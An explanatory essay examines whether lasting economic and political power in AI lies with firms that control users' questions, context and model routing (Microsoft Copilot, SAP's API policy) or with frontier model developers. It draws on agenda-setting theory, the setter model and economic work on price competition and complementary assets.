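# Whether power in AI lies in controlling the questions or the models

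## How a question reaches an AI model, and who can influence it on the way

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Between a person and a model there is usually an app, settings that an employer or software company chose, a store of records and often another program that picks the model. Economists and technology analysts disagree about where in this chain lasting power lies. Some say it lies in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and the computing that runs them. Others say it lies in agenda-setting positions, which are points between user and model whose holder influences which requests people make, what information goes with them, or which model receives them.

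Suppose a purchasing manager at a manufacturing company needs a packaging supplier for next year. Her company uses Microsoft's office software and keeps its purchasing records in software from SAP, the German maker of business systems. She asks the AI assistant in her office software which supplier to use. Companies are already testing something similar. In an October press release, SAP (2026) quoted the head of procurement at the drug company Novartis on the pilot of a sourcing assistant the two firms developed together. He wants AI agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, to take over the "manual heavy lifting" of purchasing.

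### From the purchasing manager to the model and back

Something has to raise the matter before the manager types anything, perhaps her boss or a date in her calendar. Makers of workplace software now offer to do this too. Microsoft is previewing a "Today" view in Copilot, its office assistant, which goes through a user's mail, calendar and meetings, lists what needs attention and prepares drafts for approval. *Home*, the Microsoft post that introduced the view, says there is "no prompting required". If the view flags the manager's expiring contract with her present supplier and shows her a draft renewal, she can still ask who else sells packaging. But the question on her screen is whether to renew, and she may never get to asking about other suppliers.

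If she does ask, the question goes to an app. Hers is Copilot, which is built into the programs she already uses. That makes it her default, the option a user gets without choosing. She could instead use an app sold by a model developer. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops Claude, launched a spreadsheet tool and other office software in November that compete with Microsoft's. Her company could also pay for both. Economists call using several competing suppliers at once multi-homing. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to an index that the company Ramp computes from corporate spending. The index can count a business as a customer of more than one provider, but it leaves out AI features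 inside other software, so it may miss much of the traffic through office assistants.

A model learns almost nothing in training about this manufacturer's suppliers. More generally, Evans (2026) notes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that models do not know what goes on inside a company's SAP system. The assistant therefore has to supply context, the information that accompanies a request, such as company records, earlier conversations and instructions. According to Microsoft's documentation, when a user enters a prompt, Copilot searches the mail, chats and documents that the user has permission to see, a step Microsoft calls "grounding". Copilot then adds what it finds to the prompt, sends it to the model and returns the response to the app.

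So the manager's IT department shapes the context by granting or withholding permissions, and Microsoft shapes it by writing the software that selects from the data those permissions allow. Some selection is unavoidable. Spataro (2026) says in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and that a component named Work IQ identifies what matters for a task and what to ignore. A supplier is unlikely to appear in the answer if the search passes over the email containing its offer.

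Past prices and delivery records, though, are in SAP's software, which is the company's system of record (the software that holds an organisation's authoritative data). Another firm's assistant normally gets such data through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. In April 2026 SAP published a policy that allows autonomous AI agents to use its APIs only through an architecture that SAP endorses. In an overview of the policy, SAP (2026) cited security and the load from automated traffic, and assured customers that they may use any outside AI platform that connects in an endorsed way. Two open standards support such connections. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to data and tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers work together.

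The openness of the arrangement is still disputed. SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, gave the trade publication Techzine a narrower account, saying that outside agents have to go through Joule, SAP's own assistant. In DSAG's *New SAP API Policy*, Michael Bloch, a board member of the German-speaking SAP users' group, called it unacceptable that customers still had to guess the documents' contractual status. Tredger (2026) reported in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* that SAP's chief technology officer, Philipp Herzig, spoke in October of "full interoperability" through the company's agent gateway. In all these accounts, SAP sets the terms of access. Terms that shut out or handicap a rival assistant would be foreclosure, which means harming rivals by denying them an input or a route to customers, or by giving them worse terms for it. Whether SAP's terms have that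 effect depends on how SAP applies them.

Unless the manager picks a model herself, Copilot sends the request and its context through a router, software that decides which model receives a given request. Microsoft's router is called Auto, and Spataro describes it as balancing quality, speed and cost. In a version that Microsoft is giving to early users, Auto can also divide a complex task among several subagents, each with a model suited to its part, so more than one model may handle the supplier question. A router could also send easy requests to an open-weight model instead of a frontier model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, develops such models.

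The manager might not notice the difference. Evans thinks that when a product uses a model in the cloud, "the users don't know or care what model you used". In Copilot she could at least find out, because Microsoft promises to show on screen when Claude is in use.

The router can choose only among models that somebody has switched on. An administrator at the manager's company can turn Anthropic's models off for all its staff, but Microsoft sets the default. Early in 2026 Microsoft turned the models on by default for most commercial customers but left them off in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the countries of the European Free Trade Association. Constantin reported that Microsoft will turn them on by default in the United Kingdom on 9 December 2026. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) describes the same change for the European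 Union, where Microsoft is also moving the processing inside its European data boundary. After these changes, the models will be on in both places unless an administrator turns them off.

The chosen model then answers the request. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, as opposed to training, and both its volume and its price are usually measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Inference takes place in the data centres of cloud companies such as Google, largely on specialised chips, a market in which Nvidia has the strongest position. The model's developer can also refuse a request at this step. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a provider's terms can define acceptable content, permitted research and access to models, and can lead to the suspension of an account. A request to compare packaging suppliers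 is unlikely to breach such terms, but a request for a dossier on the private life of a supplier's owner might. A developer's conditions can also affect the use of a model without any refusal. Anthropic keeps data from some of its advanced models, mostly for up to 30 days, and according to Constantin this is why those models stay off in Copilot until an administrator opts in.

The model returns an answer, such as a ranking of suppliers with reasons. The manager can read it and decide, or she can let the assistant act on it. To act, a model needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it through a task. Several kinds of firm sell harnesses, including makers of customer-management software such as Salesforce. This autumn Salesforce demonstrated an agent that entered suppliers into an SAP system by itself, which immediately started an argument over whether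 SAP's policy allows this. *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence*, an article in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports Salesforce's defence that the agent had worked through the ordinary user interface, with service accounts, and had not called the protected APIs. Some experts thought the agent clearly breached the spirit of the policy, while others considered it a grey area.

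The dispute also matters for later questions, because later searches can find whatever an agent writes into the system of record. Microsoft also keeps the conversation in the user's chat history, and a user who gathers related work into one of Copilot's "Projects" gets answers that draw first on the material there.

### Creating value, capturing it and keeping it

Every firm on this path helps create value for the manufacturer, but how much each firm earns is a separate matter. Value capture is the share of the value a product creates that its seller keeps as profit. A small example with invented figures shows how much the value created and the value captured can differ.

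Suppose the assistant's advice saves the manufacturer €100,000 a year, and the office-software firm charges €10,000 for the assistant. The software firm spends €2,000 on its own costs and pays €5,000 to the model's developer, which spends €4,500 of that on computing. The manufacturer is then €90,000 better off, while the software firm makes a profit of €3,000 and the developer €500. The software firm captures 3 per cent of the value and the developer only 0.5 per cent, although the developer's model produced the advice. If the developer raises its charge to €7,500 and no other model would do, the software firm has to pay, so its profit falls to €500 and the developer's rises to €3,000. But if another model would work just as well, the software firm switches to it by changing a setting in its router, and the developer loses the business.

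In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur base their analysis of the AI industry on this distinction. They expect AI to create an enormous amount of value, but call it an open and perhaps existential question whether model developers can capture even a small percentage of it. Aviation is one of their precedents. Businesses of every kind have profited from air travel, while airlines typically earn net margins of 2 to 4 per cent, often less than their cost of capital. Narayanan and Kapur worry that price competition between equal sellers could keep model developers' share small too.

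Economic leverage is the ability to keep prices above cost, or to set terms, without losing customers. The test is how customers respond to a price rise or a worse contract. The definition includes terms because a firm in SAP's position may use its leverage to set conditions of access without changing its prices. Multi-homing weakens leverage because a customer with two suppliers can shift work from one to the other. Switching costs, which are the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing supplier, strengthen it. For the manufacturer, these would include the connections to SAP, the stored conversations and the habits of the staff.

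A high profit this year does not show whether leverage will last. Narayanan and Kapur warn both the industry's critics and its enthusiasts against judging the long run from quarterly accounts, because a shortage of computing can keep prices high for a while and a burst of spending on new models can reduce profits. Leverage outlasts the shortage only if customers have a reason to stay after competitors have built the same thing, or if competitors cannot build it however much they spend. Narayanan and Kapur find examples of both among businesses that invest very heavily. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, came close to a monopoly in the most advanced production. Cloud-computing companies kept customers through fees for moving data out, commitments to spend and services that are awkward to replace. Governments can weaken either kind of advantage, and Narayanan and Kapur note that lock-in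 by contract is easy for competition authorities to see.

Leverage at one step doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Evans says TSMC's hold on chipmaking has given it little or no say over the apps and services that run on its chips. He prefers his history professor's broad definition of power, the ability to make people do something they don't want to do. This definition covers a customer who would like to leave and can't. It fits politics less well, because someone who controls which options are offered may never need to overrule anybody.

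Political leverage therefore needs its own test, which is whether a firm can change what a public or a government considers or decides, compared with what they would have considered or decided if the firm had acted differently. The purchasing manager's choice of packaging does not qualify, however much money the software firm makes from it. But if a civil servant uses the same prompt box to ask which options to lay before a minister, an option that never enters the context may never reach the minister. Political scientists describe such situations formally with the setter model, in which one party controls the proposals on which others vote. Even so, having many users among civil servants or voters would not meet the test without evidence that the options or the decision changed.

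Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for a form of power between the two, in which a firm's contracts and technical decisions set socially significant conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak sees the greatest risk to human rights where people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and there is no effective review. A company could meet all four conditions without having changed any government's views.

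### The rival answers

On one view, lasting power belongs to those who set the agenda. If several models can do the job, the firm that has the user's attention, the records and the router can make the models' developers compete for its business and keep the profit. The firm also helps shape which questions people ask, and its political influence would come from this.

Another view is that power lies with the owners of frontier models and of the computing behind them. A router can only choose among models that exist and have spare capacity. If only one model can do a task, its developer sets the price and decides who may use it.

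The remaining view is that the same firms will control both the questions and the models. Narayanan and Kapur expect model developers to move "up the stack", from selling tokens to providing apps, company workflows and agents that do the work of employees. There they compete with Microsoft and Google, which bring existing customers.

The three answers differ on four points. The first is whether models are interchangeable, so that customers can replace one with another and prices fall towards cost. The second is whether defaults steer use or people go out of their way for a better assistant. The third is whether company data and workflows bind customers to a supplier or are easy to move, especially if AI does the moving. The fourth, which is uncertain, is whether a firm gains political influence by shaping the questions people put to AI.

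## The political theory of setting the agenda

The idea that whoever chooses the question has power over the answer is much older than AI. American political scientists argued about it from the late 1950s into the 1970s, mostly with city halls and school budgets in mind. Economists worked out conditions under which it holds, and these are fairly demanding.

### Choosing the conflict

A society has far more possible conflicts than its politics can take up. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1960) drew an electorate as a circle and divided it with lines at different angles. Each line groups the same people differently and so produces a different majority.

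In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, 60 rent their homes and 40 own them. Thirty of the renters moved in recently, and everybody else grew up there. The renters win an election about rents by 60 to 40, but the locals win an election about newcomers by 70 to 30, because half the renters side with all the owners. The owners can therefore join the majority by changing what the election is about, without changing anyone's mind.

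Schattschneider claimed that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". In one of his examples, from the 1890s, American conservatives revived old regional hostilities and so split the western branch of the Populists, a radical farmers' movement, from the southern branch. He also wrote that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out", and institutions can have this effect without any campaign. Legislative procedure lets some matters through and holds up others, and a conflict can hardly develop if no public body has the power to act on it.

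Schattschneider did not think that anybody can create an issue just by talking about it. He argued that millions of people try, but an issue exists only once two sides fight over it, which depends among other things on how dissatisfied people already are with the old alignment. He also did not consider a narrow agenda an abuse in itself, since no political system could survive fighting out every tension in the community. His evidence consists of historical illustrations. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (Schattschneider, 1957), an earlier version of the argument, opens with the admission that a point of view "is not something that can be proved".

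### Issues that never come to a decision

In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Robert Dahl (1958) objected that people who believe in hidden rulers can put their view in a form "virtually impossible to disprove". If a town's visible leaders turn out not to rule it, they can always suppose that somebody behind those leaders does. Dahl proposed that researchers collect key decisions on which the supposed elite wanted something different from everyone else, and check whether the elite regularly won. He then studied urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Different people generally prevailed in each field, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city.

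Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz of Bryn Mawr College replied in 1962 that power has two faces and that Dahl's school had seen only one, because counting decisions leaves out issues that never come up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths and procedures. A city council might vote freely on ten harmless motions while an eleventh, which would have hurt the main employer, was never drafted. Dahl's method would record this city as open because it would count only the ten votes.

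Studying what did not happen is difficult. The political scientist Nelson Polsby pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives, and that outsiders who pick the important ones are likely to bias their results. Bachrach and Baratz partly conceded the point to such critics. In their later book they required evidence of a conflict, if only a covert one, so a researcher has to find people whose grievance got no hearing. This did not satisfy Wolfinger. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he complained that nobody, including the inventors of the concept, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions, and that researchers could not obtain some of the necessary data.

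Bachrach and Baratz use the word "power" more strictly than these complaints suggest. In one of their examples, a sentry shouts at a man in uniform to halt, and the man does so because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries. They say the sentry has exercised no power, since the two men's aims did not conflict and the sentry's gun made no difference. They also warn against measuring power by counting victories. A president who sends Congress only bills it will like may see every one pass, but that would not show that he has power over Congress.

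### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz still looked for people with a grievance. Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power*, asked why the powerful should let a grievance form at all. He grants that A has power over B if A can get B to do what B does not want to do, which is roughly the definition that Evans applies to technology companies. But he argues that A also exercises power over B by "influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all do this. Conflict then never starts, so a researcher who looks for it will find consensus instead.

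An obvious objection is that Lukes lets an observer overrule people about their own interests. If workers say they are content and the observer says they have been misled, it is unclear what could show the observer to be wrong. Lukes answers that it is up to B to identify his own real interests, when he can choose with some independence from A. Lukes also accepts a burden of proof, because every claim that A has exercised power implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. In an open quarrel we know what B wanted instead, but without one, whoever makes the claim has to produce other evidence of what B would have done and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it.

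Lukes's best case is a study that Matthew Crenson published in the same year as Wolfinger's complaint. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities took so long to make an issue of dirty air. He compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with equally bad pollution and similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and dominated, did not act until 1962. According to Crenson, the company hardly intervened, but its reputation was enough to keep the matter off the agenda for years. When campaigners approached its executives, they agreed that pollution was terrible but took no position. Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power.

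The comparison with East Chicago gives some evidence of what Gary might have done under other employers. But it covers only two cities, and Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it acted. Lukes himself notes how favourable the case is. Hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not breathe poison, at least if they can keep their jobs. On most political questions, there is no such agreement about what people would have wanted.

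The best-known attempt to measure agenda-setting studied the mass media, which Lukes mentions. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked which problems the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with the political coverage in the newspapers, news magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between the emphasis the media's major items gave each campaign issue and the emphasis voters gave it was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

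The correlation is less overwhelming than it looks. It runs across a handful of issues, so 100 interviews yield only a few points to compare, and it matches voters as a group with the media as a group, without checking what any one voter had read. Most importantly, it does not show what caused what. Editors may print what their readers already worry about, or a war may worry both. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that their correlations did not prove an effect, and causation became a main point of later criticism. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder addressed it in 1982 with experiments in New Haven. They added stories about a chosen problem to the television news that some participants watched over several days. Those who saw extra stories on weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem. News coverage can therefore change people's priorities, though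 we cannot tell from a rise in the importance of defence which defence policy anybody will support.

### How much a monopoly over proposals is worth

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built a model that gives the size of an agenda-setter's advantage, which nothing above does. A town votes on a public budget. One body, the setter, writes the only proposal, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, which the law usually fixes in advance, for instance at zero or at last year's amount. The setter wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely think that more schooling is good for the town.

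Suppose, using invented figures, that the deciding voter wants spending of 40 and dislikes each unit above that as much as each unit below it. The reversion point is 10, so rejecting a proposal would leave her 30 units short of what she wants. Any proposal from 10 to 70 is at least as good for her. The setter proposes 70 and wins, because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. The voter would have preferred 50 or 60, but neither is on the ballot.

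With symmetric preferences, the largest proposal that passes is twice the voter's ideal minus the reversion point, or 2 × 40 − 10 = 70. If the reversion point is 30, the setter gets only 2 × 40 − 30 = 50. If the reversion point is 40 or more, nothing higher can pass, and the setter does best to leave it unchanged.

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if the setter can spend some money without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. A school board that can spend 30 without a vote ends up with 50, while a board that must ask for everything above 10 ends up with 70, because it can threaten the town with nearly closed schools. For the same reason, they doubted a plan then before Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. If Congress was unwilling to let a programme disappear, the threat of a zero budget might help the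 agency that ran it.

They also suggested a test. An Oregon school district could levy a certain sum without a vote, based on its 1916 spending and raised by 6 per cent a year. The sum did not depend on current spending, and the school board could not change it. In many districts it was low or zero. If the setter model is right, those districts should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a large 1916 base, whereas the base should make no difference if competition between proposals governs the outcome. The 1978 article makes this prediction but reports no result.

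If a rival can propose freely, it can beat the setter's 70 with 60, the setter can answer with 50, and so on until one of them offers 40, the voter's ideal, which no other proposal can beat. Even a rival who could offer only 55 would help the voter. That plan is 15 units from her ideal, so she would reject anything above 55 from the setter. A rival's offer thus works just like a better reversion point, and a good offer can make up for a terrible one. The distance between what the voter wants and the best she can get by saying no limits the setter. The setter's power therefore depends on being the only one who can propose and on the voter having a bad fallback.

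The model simplifies a good deal by assuming a single vote, full turnout and a setter who knows what everybody wants. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, observed that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The restriction to a single vote makes a large difference. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter make a series of proposals, each adapted to the result of the earlier votes. The setter then gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback was, even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to later proposals in advance. This result requires a wide range of possible policies, such as different ways of dividing money among groups. A single voter in the budget example, by contrast, could keep refusing anything above 70. In a legislature, though, a good fallback may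 protect people less than the 1978 model implies, and exclusivity may matter more.

### Formal and real authority

The voter in these models knows what she is voting on, but in an office the person who decides often knows little or nothing about what they are deciding. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

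In the basic version of their model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which of several projects is worth doing. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will choose blindly. If the boss has found out, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate has, he proposes the one he prefers, and she approves it if their interests are close enough that his preferred project is, on average, better for her than doing nothing. Suppose he finds out nine times in ten and she finds out twice in ten, independently of each other. Then he is informed and she is not 72 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and in those cases his choice prevails, although she always has the right to overrule him.

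Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from a boss to a subordinate. A boss with too much to do learns less about each case. In the example, if she is informed in only one case in ten, the subordinate's share rises to 81 per cent. Urgent decisions and having several superiors also strengthen him. The boss gives up some control but gets more initiative from the subordinate, who has more reason to work on his proposals if he expects them to stand.

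### What carries over to AI

A person at home who dislikes an assistant's answer can rephrase her question or put it to another company's assistant. She is like the voter with a rival proposer, so under the setter model the first assistant's maker has only a little room to steer her. If the time and bother of going elsewhere are as bad for her as an error of 8 units, the maker can move her from 40 to 48 before she leaves. Experiments with search defaults give some evidence of how often people do go elsewhere.

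The comparison understates the purchasing manager's problem in one respect. The voter knows that she wants 40 and can read the figure 70 on the ballot, but a manager whose assistant has passed over a supplier's email does not know that there is anything to object to. Rephrasing the request will not help if every search leaves out the same email, and a second assistant will help only if it searches differently or draws on other sources. Five competing assistants could all have the same gap.

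Her case is closer to a nondecision, which raises an old difficulty with that idea. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticised Bachrach and Baratz for conflating covert control with a more general mobilisation of bias. The supplier loses the order whether the company quietly moves its partners' products up a list, which is covert control, or uses a search that happens to favour recent messages over old ones, a bias that perhaps nobody intended. In the second case, investigating the company's motives would turn up nothing.

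An employee whose company has approved one assistant and blocked the rest has no rival proposer to turn to. If she rejects the assistant's draft, her reversion point is to do the work herself. That is tolerable with a month to spare, but if she is renewing a contract that expires tonight, she will probably accept the draft, much as the voter accepts 70. A software company may have more control over the fallback than a school board has. It can make the manual route slow or, as SAP does with its programming interfaces, set the terms on which other companies' agents reach the data.

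Yet her employer created this monopoly. The company chose the assistant and can approve another, and its administrators can switch some models off for everybody, so some of the agenda-setting power in a workplace belongs to the IT department. The seller may therefore face a customer with good alternatives even where the employee has none, and it has an agenda setter's power over that customer only to the extent that changing supplier is expensive.

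Figures on how often users accept an assistant's suggestions would not measure its power over the agenda. In Bachrach and Baratz's example, a president gets all his bills passed because he has guessed what Congress wants, and a good assistant may have a high acceptance rate for the same reason. Measuring its power would require knowing what users would have done with a different assistant. Researchers could try to find out by adapting Crenson's method and comparing similar offices that happen to use different assistants.

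Aghion and Tirole's argument probably fits government better than the setter model does, because officials often approve papers they have had no time to check. A minister has the right to decide, but the civil servant who prepares her options may have much of the real authority. If he has an AI assistant gather the material, some of that authority passes to whoever determines what the assistant retrieves. Overload and urgency, which give the subordinate more real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model, are also good reasons to use an assistant. But the boss in that model accepts the subordinate's proposals only while she thinks his interests are close enough to hers. A minister who learned that the assistant's maker had a stake in the policy would have reason to examine the options herself.

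The assistant may give good arguments that the civil servant thinks over and accepts. Lukes wondered whether such rational persuasion is a form of power and was inclined to answer both yes and no, because it changes what a person does, but the person has accepted the reasons for himself. Experiments need not settle this question to test whether AI suggestions change people's opinions.

Some recent work applies the vocabulary of agenda-setting to the people who build AI. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that a few large companies have disproportionate influence over what counts as "open" AI, and so over which problems researchers and regulators take up. They add that the owners of PyTorch, a widely used software framework for building models, can shape the field's default designs, workflows and benchmarks. Their own evidence comes from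 a workshop on the future of open AI. The point about PyTorch comes from their review of earlier writing, and they do not measure how far its owners have redirected anyone's research.

Smith and colleagues also give an example about users' questions, in which users found that DeepSeek's model would not talk about Tiananmen Square. The omission comes from the model, and a company that owns only the app did not choose it. That company could send such questions to another model, if one without the same gap is available and somebody has noticed that the answer is missing.

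## The economic case for holding the customer rather than the model

A company that stands between users and models can profit from its position without changing what users ask, as long as several developers can supply the answer and must go through the company to reach the user. Economists studied such arrangements in other industries long before AI, and the analysts who expect AI profits to go to the owners of apps and workflows mostly apply that research.

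### Price competition between equal sellers

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the basic mechanism in 1883. Suppose two AI labs sell equally good answers that cost each of them 2 cents to produce. If one charges 6 cents, the other can charge 5.9 and take all the customers. The first can then drop to 5.8, and so on until both charge 2. At that point neither gains by changing its price, because raising it would lose every customer and cutting it would lose money on every answer. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because a single competitor is enough to eliminate a monopolist's entire profit.

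The 2 cents pay only for inference. Training costs the same however many answers a lab sells, so a lab that spent a billion dollars on training and sells each answer at the cost of inference never recovers any of the billion. A lab that foresees this may stop training new models, which would leave the other without a competitor and end the price competition.

Narayanan and Kapur think that the sale of inference meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. Buyers can see on hundreds of benchmarks that the leading models perform alike, and the labs have similar costs because new methods spread quickly. A lab can serve customers anywhere, whereas many railways had a local monopoly. An agreement among the leading labs to keep prices up would probably fail, because customers could turn to slightly weaker models. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that to recover an investment of $4 to $8 trillion within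 five years at a net margin of 5 per cent, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 to $32 trillion. The upper figure is a quarter of the world's present output.

Bertrand's model covers a single round of pricing and leaves out switching costs. It also assumes that each seller can serve the whole market. If customers make 100 requests and two labs each have the computing for only 40, neither can take the other's customers, and both can charge well above the 2 cents it costs to serve a request. Chips are now scarce enough for this exception to matter.

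### Dividing eight cents

Suppose an app sits between two labs and the user. An answered request is worth 10 cents to the user and costs 2 cents to serve, which leaves 8 cents to divide. Who gets them depends on whether one lab is better than the other and whether the user can choose between apps.

| Market | Labs | App | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Two equal labs, one app controls access | 0 | 8 | 0 |
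| B. One better lab, one app controls access | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| C. Two equal labs, competing apps | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| D. One better lab, competing apps | 6 | 0 | 2 |

In market A the labs bid each other down to 2 cents, and the app charges the user 10. This assumes that the labs do not collude, that each has enough capacity, and that the app can switch labs for free and has no costs of its own. It also assumes that the user has no other way to reach a model and that the app can charge each user exactly what the answer is worth to her. An ordinary subscription cannot do that because it costs everyone the same, so people who value the answers highly keep part of the gain.

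In market B the next-best model's answer is worth 4 cents and sells at its cost of 2. The app could earn 2 cents with that model, so it will pay the better lab up to 8, which also leaves it 2. The lab then earns 6 cents, the difference in value between the two answers. This is the most it can earn, because the calculation assumes the lab makes a final offer that the app can only accept or refuse. An app that brings the lab much of its business could bargain for part of the 6 cents.

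In market C the apps are in the same position as the labs. If one charges 10 cents, another can charge 9, and the price falls to 2. This assumes that the user can change apps as easily as an app can change models, and that no app does anything with the answer that the others can't. Market D adds a better lab to these competing apps. The lab still earns up to 6 cents, but the remaining 2 cents go to the user.

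In the example, a lab's profit depends on its lead over the next lab, and an app's profit depends on its control of access to customers. Even when models are interchangeable, an app is profitable only if it is harder to replace than they are.

### Which assets are hard to replace

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece studied why inventors so often lose out to other firms. He argued that when imitation is easy, the profit may go to the owners of complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to bring an invention to market, such as manufacturing, sales and servicing.

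*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the argument, opens with EMI, the British electronics and record company that developed the CT scanner. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and had left the business within eight. The machine was complicated, so hospitals needed training and maintenance, and competitors such as General Electric already knew how to sell to hospitals and support them.

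Not every complementary asset earns its owner a profit. Teece calls an asset generic if it needs no tailoring to the invention, like most of the machinery in a running-shoe factory. Anyone can usually buy or rent such assets. With a specialised asset, either the asset or the invention depends on the other. With cospecialised assets, the dependence is mutual, as it was between Mazda's rotary engine and the special repair shops it needed. A text box that passes questions to a model is generic, since any competent programmer can build one. Permission to read a manufacturer's purchasing records in SAP, together with tested connections to them, is much harder to replace.

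Strong protection of the invention changes the outcome. In Teece's petrochemical example, a firm could license a process and keep control of the catalyst, because customers could not learn how to make it by analysing its structure. A customer that broke the contract risked losing its supply of the catalyst and possibly having to close its plant. A lab that serves its model only from its own data centres keeps similar control, because customers never receive the trained parameters. But secrecy protects the lab only against copying, not against another lab reaching the same result independently.

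In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) applied the argument to AI, which he classed as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and leads to inventions in other fields. He wrote that pioneers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. Much deep-learning software was open source, so a firm needed something else to make money with it, such as large amounts of good data and a distinct product. Teece wrote this before labs sold access to general-purpose models on today's scale and before frontier training became so expensive.

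An app may also be hard to replace because of who else uses it. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole analysed platforms that serve two groups of users in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003). A payment-card network, for example, has to attract both shoppers and shops, and each group cares how many of the other have joined. If the network needs 5 cents per payment, it may do more business by taking all 5 from the shops, because free cards attract shoppers, who in turn attract shops. The network has less power over shops when shoppers carry more than one card, which is called multi-homing. A shop can refuse an expensive card if most of its customers carry another one, but if they carry only that card, it has to pay or lose the sale.

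An assistant could gain a second side in this way if shops, suppliers or software developers had to be present in it to reach its users. Developers wrote programs for Microsoft's Windows because it had the users, and those programs led more people to buy it. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans doubts that assistants will repeat this. A developer can support both OpenAI's and Google's standards, perhaps with AI writing the code. Some businesses will also resist becoming a function inside another company's assistant. Instacart, the American grocery-delivery company, makes all its profits from showing advertisements, so it loses advertising revenue if customers order without opening its app.

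Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School and Michael Raynor generalized the argument in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003). When one component of a product becomes standard and interchangeable, they argued, attractive profits usually become possible at a neighbouring stage, where firms can still win customers by improving products that are not yet good enough. One of their examples is IBM's personal computer, which IBM assembled from other firms' parts. Competitors copied it, and the profits went to Microsoft for the operating system and Intel for the processor. In the 1980s, Teece had presented the same computer as a classic success.

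Christensen called this the law of conservation of attractive profits, but the profit need not reappear elsewhere in the chain. If the labs are equal and the apps compete, the 8 cents go to the user. Even when the profit does reappear, it could go to the chipmakers below the labs as well as to the apps above them.

### The argument in 2026

Evans argues against the labs in terms close to Bertrand's. In February 2026 he counted about half a dozen organisations with competitive frontier models, which overtook each other every few weeks. He knew of no mechanism that would make a lead permanent. A social network improves for each user as others join, but a chatbot's memory of past conversations only makes leaving less convenient for that user. In July he added, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, that Mark Zuckerberg's and Elon Musk's companies had returned to the leaderboards from nothing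 within six months.

Evans thinks the outcome depends on how many tasks need a frontier model, whether the frontier keeps moving faster than costs fall, whether several labs keep up with it, and how much software, data and selling a customer needs around the model. He imagines one extreme in which "two or three giant minds" have enormous pricing power, and another in which dozens of routers hold real-time auctions where hundreds of low-margin suppliers compete for each task. He says nobody can know which it will be, but that current conditions point towards commodity infrastructure and something would have to change to produce any other outcome.

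That last step is weaker than it looks. A forecast that requires no change has an advantage in a stable industry, but few of the conditions Evans describes have been stable for long. He names some possible changes himself, including a new network effect, one lab pulling ahead through better products, and governments restricting open-weight models or extending export controls.

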